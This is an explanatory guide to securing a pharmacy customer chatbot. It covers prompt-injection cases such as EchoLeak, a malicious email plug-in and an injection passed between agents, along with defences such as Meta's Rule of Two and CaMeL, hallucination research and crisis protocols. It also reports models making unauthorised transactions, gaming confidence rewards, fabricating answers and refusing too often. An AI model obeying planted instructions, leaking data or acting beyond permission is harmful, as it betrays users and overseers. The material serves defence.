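In June 2025, researchers at Aim Security disclosed a flaw called EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches an organisation's emails and files. An outsider could send an employee an ordinary-looking email containing instructions for the assistant. When the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, the search component could retrieve that email along with confidential documents. The planted instructions caused the model to put some of the confidential material into the web address of an image. When the employee's browser tried to load the image, it sent the address, including the confidential material, towards the attacker.

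The employee didn't have to click on anything or even open the email. Microsoft had a filter for planted instructions and another for outside links, but the researchers found wording and formatting that got past both. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said it knew of no affected customers.

The page that displayed Copilot's replies sent data to strangers, even though Copilot had no tool for doing so. Developers should therefore treat a model's output like text from an unknown visitor. The pharmacy's page can show replies as plain text, load no outside images and link only to addresses on a fixed list. Its server should pass an order number to the database as a value and never run a database command that the model wrote. According to ReversingLabs, OWASP's 2026 definition of this kind of weakness now includes displays that fetch links automatically.

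Developers should also expect outsiders to read the hidden context. 凤凰网's *Claude新旗舰刚发，95万字绝密提示词被扒光了* (2026) reports that a hacker published the hidden instructions and tool descriptions of Anthropic's coding tool on the day Claude Fable 5.2 came out. Passwords and access keys belong in the program that carries out tool calls, where the model never sees them. The refund rules are less sensitive once code enforces them, because a fraudster who learns of the £50 limit can ask for £49 but still needs a matching order.

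### Parts from other companies

A plug-in can attack the application from inside. Its description goes into the hidden context, so its author can write text that the model receives with every question. Its code may also run with the application's permissions. In September 2025, the security company Koi reported on a plug-in that let AI assistants send email. Fifteen versions had worked as expected, but the next one secretly copied every message to an outside address.

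A check before the first installation would have found nothing wrong with that plug-in. The pharmacy needs to keep using the exact version it has examined, turn off automatic updates, and read and test each change before accepting it. A checksum, a short code calculated from a file's contents, shows whether the file is the one the pharmacy examined, but not whether that file was safe.

Some downloaded models come in file formats that can run hidden code when a program opens them, so the pharmacy should choose a format that stores only numbers. It can't inspect billions of parameters for deliberately planted behaviour, so it has to rely on the provider's reputation and on tight limits on what the model can read and do. For data such as the leaflets, it should record where each file came from and who last changed it.

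### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's rule is a quick test of a whole design. Until someone can reliably detect and refuse prompt injections, an agent should have no more than two of the following properties within one session:

- [A] It processes untrustworthy input.
- [B] It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- [C] It can change something or communicate with the outside.

A session lasts until the agent starts again with an empty context. An agent that needs all three properties in one session should act only with human approval or another reliable check. Data theft requires all three because the agent has to read the attacker's planted text, access private data and send that data out. Meta's email assistant becomes safer if it reads messages only from trusted senders, can't reach the real inbox, or needs a person's approval before sending each message.

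The pharmacy's chatbot has all three properties. Even without reviews, it reads messages from customers, some of whom are fraudsters. The pharmacy can split the chatbot into two parts. One answers questions about medicines from the leaflets and has no access to orders or refunds. The other handles orders and has no access to reviews, and the code around its refund tool is the reliable check on refunds. The second part shouldn't receive the first part's conversation, because it could contain planted text.

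The rule is useful because a team can apply it to a diagram of the application in an afternoon, but it protects against the most serious results of prompt injection only if the developer has classified everything correctly. Before EchoLeak, a team could easily have decided that Copilot's chat window had no way to communicate with outsiders. Meta says the rule doesn't deal with an agent's own mistakes, excessive privileges or misinformation in a reply, so a planted review could still make the medicine chatbot praise a counterfeit. Meta published no measurement of how many tasks agents can no longer do under the rule, and that number will depend on which property a developer gives up.

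### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, divides the work between two models and a program that supervises them. Suppose a customer of the pharmacy writes, "Refund my order if the courier lost it."

The first model, the planner, sees this request and the descriptions of the tools, but never the courier's note. It writes a short program that fetches the order, has the second model read the note, and issues a refund if the note says the parcel is lost. The second model, which has no tools, reads the note and answers yes or no. An interpreter runs the program line by line and labels every value with its source and who may read it. Before each tool call, it checks the labels against the developer's policies. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a policy that would suit the pharmacy: the payment tool must never run if the recipient or the amount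 comes from untrusted text.

CaMeL guarantees that planted text can't add a step to the plan. If the courier's note contains an instruction to email the customer's address to somebody, the program won't do it, because the planner never read the note and the program has no line that sends email. The text can still influence which of the planned steps run. A forged note could make the second model answer "yes" and trigger a refund, or corrupt a summary that the customer later reads. Policies stop such manipulation only where the developer has written one that applies.

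CaMeL also treats the user's input as trusted. This is sensible for a personal assistant, which should protect its user, but a customer of the pharmacy could lie about a parcel, and the planner would treat the claim as trusted input. The pharmacy would therefore still need its refund rules if it used CaMeL.

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models on 112 professional tasks in a system where one agent delegates work to others. Protecting each agent with CaMeL lowered the share of tasks completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. This is partly because the planner has to write its program before it sees any results, whereas an ordinary agent can adjust its plan after an unexpected reply.

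On a separate set of attacks, CaMeL cut the average success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. Nearly all of that improvement came from two older models. Without CaMeL, the attacks succeeded 1.5% of the time against Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5. These results alone would not justify using CaMeL with a strong model. The better argument for it is that real attackers adapt, unlike the fixed attacks in this benchmark, and CaMeL's guarantee about added steps holds however persuasive the planted text is.

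The guarantee fails when one agent instructs another. In an experiment by Peters-Gill and colleagues, a user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague. Someone had planted an instruction in the applicant database. The first two agents correctly treated it as data, but the coordinating agent then included the summary in its request to a third agent, which trusted the whole request. The third agent's planner added a step that emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. The researchers fixed this by sending instructions and data between agents through separate channels. No attack then succeeded, but task completion fell by a further 3.2 points.

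CaMeL checks each tool call as it happens, so it can't easily enforce a rule about a whole run, such as one requiring staff to resolve every open incident before the agent finishes. It may also detect a forbidden step only after most of the work is done. Nikolaou and colleagues add a check of the complete plan before any tool runs, and return a faulty plan to the model for repair. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that features of Python, the programming language CaMeL's planner uses, make plans difficult to analyze in advance.

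### Tired users and lost usefulness

Many security guides recommend human confirmation to address these gaps. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* calls for mandatory confirmation of payments, data exports and destructive operations. The usual objection is that people who see the same question all day stop reading it, and Meta says its own rule can fail when users blindly confirm a warning.

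OpenAI's results suggest that confirmations help most when a model often acts without permission. In deliberately difficult workplace tests, GPT-5.6 Sol made unauthorised transactions in 38.0% of cases. When OpenAI gave it a policy on when to ask the user first, this fell to 7.4%. For Astra, the same policy lowered the rate from 6.8% to 4.3%. The policy relies on the model to recognise when it should ask, and the remaining cases show that this can fail. Code that blocks every payment until a person approves it does not rely on the model in this way, though a tired person may still approve a payment by mistake.

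Asking the customer to confirm an action can reveal that planted text has steered the chatbot. This check is useless if the customer is the fraudster, so a member of staff has to decide in that case. The confirmation screen should take the order, amount and recipient directly from the pharmacy's records, because a summary by the model could repeat false information it was given.

The objection is therefore a reason to require fewer and better confirmations. Under TechRepublic's rule, the pharmacy's staff would have to approve a £6 refund that already matches an order and goes back to the original card. If the pharmacy receives 20 claims a day and the code can safely settle 12, staff have eight to examine, all large, repeated or otherwise unusual, and are more likely to read each one properly.

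The complaint that isolation makes assistants less useful is stronger, since the strongest models lost 13 points. It applies mainly to general assistants, whose owners want them to read any email and act on it. A pharmacy's chatbot does a few tasks whose steps its developer knows in advance, so the developer can write those steps in ordinary code instead of using a planner. Customers can't ask the chatbot what reviewers thought of a cough syrup, but they can still read the reviews on the product page.

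## Preventing harm from wrong answers

Caps and permissions limit what the pharmacy's chatbot can do, but they don't stop it from stating a wrong dose, which can harm a child as soon as a parent gives it. Misinformation is also near the top of OWASP's incident records. The pharmacy therefore needs measures to make false answers rarer and to catch the remaining ones before customers act on them.

### Why models state false things fluently

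A language model can learn spelling and grammar from patterns that recur throughout its training text, but no pattern lets it work out a birthday it has never read. It can still write a grammatical sentence that gives a date, and 364 of the 365 possible dates would be wrong. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum et al., 2025) argues that such errors would arise even if the training text contained no mistakes.

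Their proof compares writing statements with judging them. Imagine a quiz in which half the statements are true ones from the training text and half are false. The model can act as the judge by accepting every statement to which it gives more than a certain probability. The proof links the share of false statements the model writes to the share of the quiz it misjudges:

error rate ≥ 2 × misjudged share − (valid replies ÷ false replies) − δ

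A birthday question has two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 false ones, so the middle term is about half a percent. The last term, δ, measures the mismatch between the model's probabilities and the training text, and the first stage of training keeps it small. A model that misjudges 10% of the quiz will therefore write falsehoods at a rate of nearly 20% or higher. For facts without a pattern, the error rate is at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. Models rarely get a country's capital wrong because the training text repeats it often.

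Later training could teach the model to admit doubt, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a model with a 10% chance of being right scores higher on average by guessing. Of ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting doubt. Providers choose and adjust their models partly by these scores. The argument is plausible, but they inferred the effect from scoring rules in their 2025 paper and did not measure it in training.

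### Getting a model to decline

A follow-up study, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), tested whether scoring penalises caution by giving four models 4,326 short factual questions. In one version of the test, each model answered each question twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and declined to answer if they did not. The shares of wrong answers below are calculated from the published scores.

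| Model | Right, one answer | Right, with the check | Wrong, one answer | Wrong, with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The check removed between a third and two thirds of the errors, but a ranking that counts only right answers would put every checked model lower. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for errors in the question itself. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses L points, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above L/(1 + L). This threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1 and 90% for a penalty of 9. With the penalty stated, the checked models scored higher at every penalty level.

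Without the check, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so a model that never answered would have scored higher. At a penalty of 9, a negative score means fewer than 90% of the answers a model gave were right. The pharmacy therefore can't get safe dosage answers by telling the model to answer only when it is 99.99% sure.

Allowing a model to decline doesn't solve the problem either. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* describes a test in which 57 models had to classify 200 invented species and could answer "NA" for any they did not know. They made up a classification in 33.6% of replies, with rates ranging from 0.5% for GPT-5-nano to 92% for Llama-3.2-3B. Before choosing a model, the pharmacy can run a similar test by inventing medicine names and asking for the doses.

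Researchers are also trying to train models to use better judgment. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) proposes a way to make a model decline to answer more or less often depending on a confidence target in the prompt. An earlier method had failed to make models behave differently for different targets. Rewarding models for stating their confidence accurately can backfire, because a model can earn the reward by giving an answer that is sure to be wrong and reporting almost no confidence in it. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) found that models used "I don't know" as such an answer, though some reward formulas made this less common.

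A chatbot can also decline to answer too often. *CalibraRL* (2026) points out that it then withholds answers supported by the documents it was given. A parent who can't find out the dose from the pharmacy's chatbot may ask a general chatbot that doesn't have the leaflets.

### A smaller job and ordinary code

Kalai and colleagues describe a system that would never hallucinate because it answers only from a database of questions and answers or with a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. Such a system would be poor at conversation, but the pharmacy can partly follow its example by limiting what its chatbot answers. The chatbot might cover only products that the pharmacy sells, and leave diagnosis and changes to prescriptions to pharmacists.

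Customers sometimes ask about an order and a medicine in the same message. A chatbot that sorts messages by topic may treat "My tablets are two days late, so should I take double when they arrive?" as a question about an order and send it to a part that has no information about medicines. The sorting step should check every message for medical questions, even when most of the message is about a parcel.

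Within the permitted topics, ordinary code should do the lookups and arithmetic. Opening hours can come from a table of dates that includes public holidays, and the model only has to phrase the result. For a dose that depends on weight, the code can read the right row of a table approved by the chief pharmacist. This prevents the model from miscalculating, but the model can still pass the wrong number to the code. If a parent types "40" for a child who weighs 40 pounds (about 18 kilograms) and the code assumes kilograms, it looks up the dose for a child more than twice as heavy. A form with separate boxes for the number and the unit is safer than letting the model extract the weight from a sentence.

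### Approved documents and checked citations

For questions that a table can't answer, the chatbot can reply from approved leaflets and cite the passage it used. A citation helps only if the passage supports the reply, so the application should check this before the customer sees anything:

1. Code confirms that the cited passage exists and is the current version.
2. Code compares every number in the reply, such as a dose, an age or an interval, with the numbers in the passage.
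3. A second model judges whether the passage supports each statement.
4. If any check fails, the customer gets the approved passage itself or a pharmacist.

Checks that compare a reply with its source can still approve a dangerous reply. If the search component returns the adult leaflet for a question about a four-year-old, the reply will match its source. The application therefore also has to compare the leaflet's product, strength and age group with the question. Another reply might give the right single dose but omit the daily maximum, and it would pass because the leaflet supports every statement in it. For doses, the application should show the whole approved passage, because a summary can omit an important warning.

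None of these checks can detect that a source is outdated. Generating the answer twice doesn't help, because both answers will repeat the same old text. If a manufacturer lowers a drug's maximum dose in March and the pharmacy still has February's leaflet on file, the chatbot will accurately cite the old dose until someone replaces the file. Each document needs a named owner and an expiry date, after which the search component stops returning it. Removing old versions is as important as adding new ones, because a search can return either.

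There is little medical evidence on how well such measures work. Only five of the 21 sources in the review *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare* were empirical studies or evaluations of models. Error rates also differ widely between models. In *Augmenting patient safety surveillance in radiation oncology*, four models analysed the causes of safety incidents, and the share of cases with fabricated or inaccurate information ranged from 11% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 61% for OpenAI's o3. The rate for GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, was 32%, so a provider's newer model is not always more accurate.

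### Air Canada's contradictory link

On 11 November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight to Toronto. The site's chatbot said customers who had already travelled could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page that said the airline did not accept such requests after travel. Moffatt bought tickets at full price and applied within the 90 days, but got no refund.

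In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot had told a customer, although an employee had admitted that the chatbot used "misleading words". British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, called this argument "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. It saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. Air Canada had to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

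The airline could have foreseen this failure. Customers would obviously ask about bereavement fares, a wrong answer costs someone money, and the correct rule was already on the website. The chatbot's reply linked to the page with that rule, but this did not prevent the harm because a grieving customer had little reason to read a second page after getting a clear answer. Checking the reply against the linked page would have caught the contradiction before anyone relied on it.

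Air Canada did not tell the tribunal how its chatbot worked. The conversation took place before ChatGPT's release, so an employee may well have written the reply, perhaps under an older policy. In that case, running the same check on the stored replies every time the policy page changed would still have caught the error.

### Right once and right every time

A chatbot that usually answers correctly can still fail many of its customers. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026), a Google benchmark, tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. The questions come in 136 families of four, each with an original and three close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but they averaged 85.8% when they had to be right across repeated tries and variants. The best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%, according to *Google DeepMind's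 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026).

Repetition alone can produce a drop of about this size. If each answer has an independent 97% chance of being right, four answers will all be right only 89% of the time (0.97⁴). The benchmark also overstates how often models fail at easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept only original questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong. Given several tries, the five best models could solve at least one question in every family, so their failures reflect inconsistency more than a complete lack of ability. If 1,000 parents ask the same question and the chatbot is right 97% of the time, about 30 will get a wrong answer.

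Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with images than with text. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) found a similar weakness on harder material. The best model, Gemini 4 Carbon, got only 103 of 161 tasks with scientific images right in all three runs. If the pharmacy lets customers upload photographs of prescriptions, a pharmacist should confirm what the model has read.

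### The model alone and the model with a user

A correct model can also fail because of what people tell it and what they take from its reply. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, February 2026) reports an Oxford-led randomised trial that measured this with 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden severe headache, and agreed on the right course of action for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. Participants imagined themselves in a scenario, then chose an action and named the conditions they had considered. They were randomly assigned to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a web search or their own knowledge.

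When the models received the full scenario directly, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. They chose the right action no more often than the control group and named relevant conditions less often.

The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, partly because users left out symptoms. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with incomplete information. Users then had to choose from about two suggestions per conversation, and only 34% of the suggestions were correct. The models also made mistakes. Two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one got the correct advice to seek emergency care while the other got advice to lie down in a dark room.

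The trial's percentages may not apply directly to a chatbot released today, because all three models date from 2024 and newer ones may ask better questions. The participants were also acting out a scenario, and someone in real pain might describe it more or less fully. The trial is still a good reason for the pharmacy to design for incomplete questions. A parent who asks for "the dose for my daughter" has left out her age, her weight and any other medicine she has taken. The chatbot should ask for these before it looks anything up, and then give one clear instruction instead of a list of possibilities.

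If the parent can't supply a missing detail, or the leaflets don't cover the case, the chatbot should hand over to a pharmacist. At night, when no pharmacist is on duty, the page needs another route, such as a telephone advice line. The pharmacist should receive the customer's own words, not only the model's summary, which may have turned "she's had two already" into "she can have two". Customers in crisis need a separate, faster route.

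### Different limits for dosages and opening hours

The pharmacy can calculate an allowed error rate for each kind of question from the amount of harm it could tolerate. It first divides the number of harmful events it could tolerate in a year by the share of wrong answers that cause harm. This gives the number of wrong answers it can allow, which it then divides by the number of questions of that kind that it gets in a year. The figures here are invented and based on the earlier assumption that one wrong dose in 50 poisons somebody.

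| Question | Asked in a year | Harm and tolerable frequency | Wrong answers that cause it | Allowed error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening hours | 50,000 | Wasted trip, 100 a year | 1 in 2 | 1 in 250 |
| Rules on returns | 20,000 | Refund the pharmacy did not owe, 20 a year | 1 in 2 | 1 in 500 |
| Dosage | 40,000 | Poisoning, one in 100 years | 1 in 50 | 1 in 80,000 |

The pharmacy still treats any wrong dose in testing as a reason to stop, but it needs a planning figure to choose a design. If it allowed errors about doses as often as errors about opening hours, it would give out 160 wrong doses a year and poison about three people. Applying the stricter dosage limit to opening hours would mean passing customers to staff over trivial doubts, which would leave those staff less time for questions about medicines.

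An error rate of 1 in 80,000 is too low for the pharmacy to confirm with ordinary testing, and far below what any of the models above achieved. The model therefore shouldn't write doses. It can identify the product and patient and ask the parent to confirm both, and code can then display the approved passage word for word. For opening hours, the model can phrase the answer freely around the times the code supplies.

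Each error limit also needs a limit on handovers to staff, because a chatbot that declines every question makes no errors. The pharmacy might allow 1% of opening-hours questions and 30% of dosage questions to reach staff. The dosage handovers would then come to 12,000 a year, or about 33 a day. At four minutes each, they would take a pharmacist a little over two hours every day, and the pharmacy has to arrange that staffing before it switches the feature on.

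## Protecting minors and people in distress

A correct answer can still harm the person who asks for it. A parent may ask a pharmacy's chatbot for the maximum daily dose of paracetamol for a child, but someone in crisis could use the same answer to judge what dose is dangerous. The pharmacy didn't build the chatbot for children or suicidal customers, but it can't keep them from using it. A teenager may be using a parent's account, and someone in distress late at night may write to whatever chatbot is available.

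Minors and people in distress already use chatbots widely. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), an assessment from the American nonprofit Common Sense Media, cites a survey in which 67% of 9- to 17-year-olds had used a chatbot. They most often named ChatGPT, whose minimum age is 13. Adults also confide in chatbots. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) reports that Sophie Rottenberg, 29, described her suicidal thoughts to a chatbot before her death, but not to her therapist, parents or best friend.

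### How common distress is

The best-known estimates come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). OpenAI wrote detailed guides describing the signs of each problem and good and bad replies, and had outside clinicians review them. It then looked for those signs in real ChatGPT conversations. It also scored replies to more than 1,000 deliberately difficult test conversations for each problem.

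| Sign | Users in a week | Messages | Good replies, earlier GPT-5 | Good replies, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 77% | 91% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 50% | 97% |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 27% | 92% |

ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% meant 1.2 million people, as the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* points out. By September 2026 it had over a billion, and the same share would now be 1.5 million, but OpenAI does not appear to have published a newer estimate.

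The percentages are uncertain because the signs are so rare. If a detector wrongly flagged only 0.07% of users, those errors would make up almost half of the 0.15%. The user figure for suicide could also miss people at risk, because it counts only explicit signs, while the message figure includes hints. The three groups overlap, so adding their percentages would count some people more than once.

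The scores for good replies measure agreement with OpenAI's own guides. Clinicians who compared the new model with GPT-4o found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable replies. But they agreed with one another on only 71% to 77% of ratings, so experts don't share a single standard for a good reply.

If the 0.05% rate held for the pharmacy's 200,000 medicine questions a year, about 100 would show signs of suicidal thinking, or two a week. The number could be lower, because few people confide in a shop, or higher, because this shop sells medicines. Either way, the pharmacy needs a plan for handling these messages before the first one arrives.

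### A crisis protocol, step by step

A crisis protocol starts with detection, which has to cover the whole conversation. A customer may mention losing her job in one message and ask ten messages later how many tablets the largest pack contains. The application should store a risk flag in ordinary code, so that it doesn't depend on the model's memory, and shouldn't clear the flag if the user retracts a statement. In one of the Youth AI Safety Institute's tests, a simulated teenager described three sleepless days and hearing voices, then claimed to be joking. ChatGPT still recommended talking to an adult, but told the user that it had removed the disclosures from its memory.

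The chatbot's reply should then be short and plain, and ask whether the person is safe right now. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reports that OpenAI had begun sending conversations with signs of acute distress to a slower reasoning model, which follows safety guidelines more consistently. The pharmacy can do the same if its provider offers such a model. An hour into a conversation about disordered eating, ChatGPT asked the tester to rate it in the App Store. To avoid this, the pharmacy should switch off surveys and product suggestions once a conversation is flagged.

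The chatbot must withhold fatal amounts, methods of self-harm, and ways to hide it, even if the user later gives an innocent reason for asking. The code that displays approved dosage passages must also check the self-harm flag, or it will show the daily maximum that the model has just withheld. The pharmacy can go further than most developers by holding an order until a pharmacist has spoken to the customer. Refusals must still include the emergency number, because a parent whose toddler has swallowed tablets needs it at once.

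Models seem to have improved most at withholding this kind of help. In August 2025, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, judged more than half of ChatGPT's 1,200 replies to researchers posing as 13-year-olds to be dangerous. A year later, the Youth AI Safety Institute found that ChatGPT did not directly facilitate suicide, self-harm or eating disorders in its tests. The two groups used different prompts and standards, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

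Directing people in distress to help has proved harder. The institute ran more than 4,000 prompts, about half before and half after OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026. Three psychiatrists had decided in advance that 201 of its 390 mental-health prompts should receive a crisis referral. The table shows how ChatGPT answered those 201 on accounts registered to 13-year-olds.

| Share of replies that | Before launch | After launch |
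|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referred the user to a specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
| Offered a hotline, a professional or a general medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged talking to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Used urgent language, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |

The drop from 77% to 74% is only about six prompts and could easily be chance. The ten-point drops are less likely to be chance, but the teen settings may not have caused them, because the underlying model may also have changed between the two rounds. On suicide and self-harm alone, the share of ChatGPT's replies that named a hotline fell from 88% to 77% after the launch. ChatGPT also gave crisis resources for 27 of 30 questions about ADHD that needed none, and users who see a helpline under every answer may stop noticing it.

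When the flag is set, the pharmacy can use ordinary code instead of the model to show a fixed panel with a helpline that works where the customer lives. A model trained largely on American text may suggest 988, the US crisis line, to a customer in Leeds. Someone should ring each number on the list regularly to check that it still works.

Human reviewers then need enough time to read the flagged messages. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that can't keep up with the messages it has to examine. The pharmacy would have fewer to review. At the 0.5% false positive rate assumed earlier, staff would see about three flags a day, and if the detector caught 90 of the 100 worrying messages a year, roughly one flag in twelve would be real. A pharmacist can read that many, but at night the flags have to reach someone on call.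 If no one is on call, the page must say that nobody is reading the messages and show the helpline.

### When to contact someone else

Contacting a third party can save a life, but it can also put someone in danger. One of the institute's invented teenagers lived with an abusive father, so an automatic message to her parent would have gone to him. The pharmacy should therefore have a staff member decide whether to contact anyone, and do so without the customer's agreement only when there is an immediate threat to life.

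| What the customer writes | What the application does | Who else learns of it |
|---|---|---|
| Sounds low or hopeless | Answers kindly, mentions a support line and continues to help | Nobody |
| Hints at suicide or asks for a fatal amount | Withholds the amount, asks about safety and shows the crisis line | A pharmacist, who offers to join the chat |
| States a plan or has taken something | Puts the emergency number first and keeps the chat open | A pharmacist immediately, who may send an ambulance to the customer's address |

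OpenAI relies mainly on alerts to parents who have linked their accounts to a teenager's. The institute tested these alerts with more than a dozen new linked accounts, in conversations lasting from under five minutes to an hour. Every conversation contained explicit disclosures, but none produced an alert. In separate tests lasting weeks, the institute received four alerts. Two came before the launch, three hours and three days after the first crisis-level disclosure. The other two came after the launch, within an hour of testing on those topics.

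OpenAI objects that a new link takes several hours to activate and that the testers didn't wait long enough, according to NPR's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026). The institute replies that some accounts had been linked for longer than that and still produced no alerts. It is hard to say how often alerts fail on fully active accounts without knowing how many such accounts were tested. But a worried parent who links the accounts would face the same delay, and OpenAI added the three-hour requirement to its help pages only after the test.

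A smaller service can make contact faster. The institute reports that, in its tests of mental health apps made for teenagers, an explicit disclosure led to a phone call to a parent or guardian within 15 minutes. The tests covered five apps and more than 3,100 exchanges, according to Common Sense Media's *Some AI Mental Health Apps Are Actively Harmful for Teens* (2026). However, not all the apps designed for mental health were safe. The Nightly's *Some AI mental health apps are harmful for kids, says report* states that Sonar and Alongside, which schools provide, were rated minimal and low risk, while Wysa, which anyone can download, was rated unacceptable.

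### Why safeguards weaken in long conversations

In November 2025, Common Sense Media and a Stanford laboratory tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI using teen accounts. They found that the chatbots' performance "degraded dramatically" in longer conversations (Harrison Dupré, *Report Finds That Leading Chatbots Are a Disaster for Teens*). Meta replied that the test predated important safety updates (Education Week, 2025).

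Several causes probably contribute. After a hundred messages, the developer's instructions are a small part of the text that the model reads. That text also includes the model's own replies, so an hour of warm agreement makes more agreement likely. If the conversation exceeds the model's input limit, software may drop or summarise the oldest messages, including the one in which the user mentioned suicide.

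OpenAI tests how reliable its models are in long conversations based on real situations, chosen because the models are likely to fail in them. In October 2025, it estimated that its latest models stayed more than 95% reliable. If reliability is 95% per reply and failures are independent, a conversation with 20 risky replies would include at least one failure 64% of the time (1 − 0.95²⁰). OpenAI's test cases are harder than ordinary use, but people in distress may write for hours.

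The pharmacy can run a simple version of this test. Clinicians write a disclosure and a dangerous question, and the team asks the question at messages 2, 20 and 40, with ordinary messages about parcels in between. If the chatbot refuses at first but answers later in the conversation, the team can repeat the crisis instructions near the end of the model's input or lower the limit on conversation length. If a customer flagged as at risk reaches that limit, the system should transfer them to a person and never just close the chat.

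### Telling children from adults

The simplest age check asks for a date of birth. This collects little personal information, but any child can enter a false date. OpenAI's system estimates age from the account's history, hours of use, conversation topics and stated age, so it doesn't rely solely on the user's honesty. Adults whom it misjudges can prove their age through an outside identity service. Identity checks are harder to fool, though a teenager may borrow a parent's document, and some adults have no suitable papers or don't want to hand them over.

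Age prediction can mistake minors for adults and adults for minors. Suppose an application has a million users, of whom 100,000 are under 18, and its system recognises 90% of the minors but misjudges 5% of the adults. Then 10,000 minors are given the adult version, and 45,000 adults are given the teenage version, where they make up a third of the users. A cutoff that catches more minors also misjudges more adults. OpenAI planned to choose the under-18 version whenever age was uncertain, according to brainai-pro's *Building Towards Age Prediction* (2025).

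The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens and will auto-enrol under-18s* notes that OpenAI had not said how accurate its age-prediction system was when ChatGPT for Teens came out. The institute tried to trigger the system with several accounts registered to 19-year-olds. Over seven days, testers sent roughly 1,000 prompts about puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework. None of the accounts switched to the teen version, even after a tester claimed to be 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it. Seven days may be too short for a system that learns from an account's history, but ChatGPT did not need to predict an age that the tester had already stated.

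In *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), OpenAI promises stronger limits on content about self-harm, violence, eating disorders and sex for users it judges to be under 18. With these users, ChatGPT should refuse romantic roleplay, avoid implying that it has feelings, and remind them to take breaks. Parents who link accounts can set quiet hours and receive alerts. The institute found that explicit sexual roleplay stayed blocked, but that a teenager could get around quiet hours by changing the device's time zone. OpenAI still trains its models on these users' conversations by default, as it does with adults' conversations.

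Parental controls also depend on families using them. Both the teenager and the parent have to opt in, as Fortune (2026) reports, and the teenager can unlink the accounts at any time. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* argues from experience with social media that such controls don't help most families, because people don't understand or adopt them.

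The age on a pharmacy account is weak evidence of the user's age, because the account belongs to the person who pays and someone else may be typing. The pharmacy should therefore give everyone the protections that barely restrict adults, such as preventing the chatbot from flirting or stating a fatal dose. Document checks make sense only where age changes what the pharmacy may sell.

### Companion chatbots

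A companion chatbot plays a friend, a partner or a fictional character, and its developer usually wants people to keep coming back. This makes safety harder, because a reply that encourages a lonely user to spend time with other people works against that goal. Character.AI, one of the best-known companies in this field, faces lawsuits over harm to teenagers. In October 2025, it announced that it would end open-ended chats for under-18s by 25 November and limit them to two hours a day until then.

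Removing the feature is more reliable than trying to make every reply safe, but it protects only the minors the age check identifies. It may also distress teenagers who have grown attached to a character, which is a reason to end the chats gradually and offer other support.

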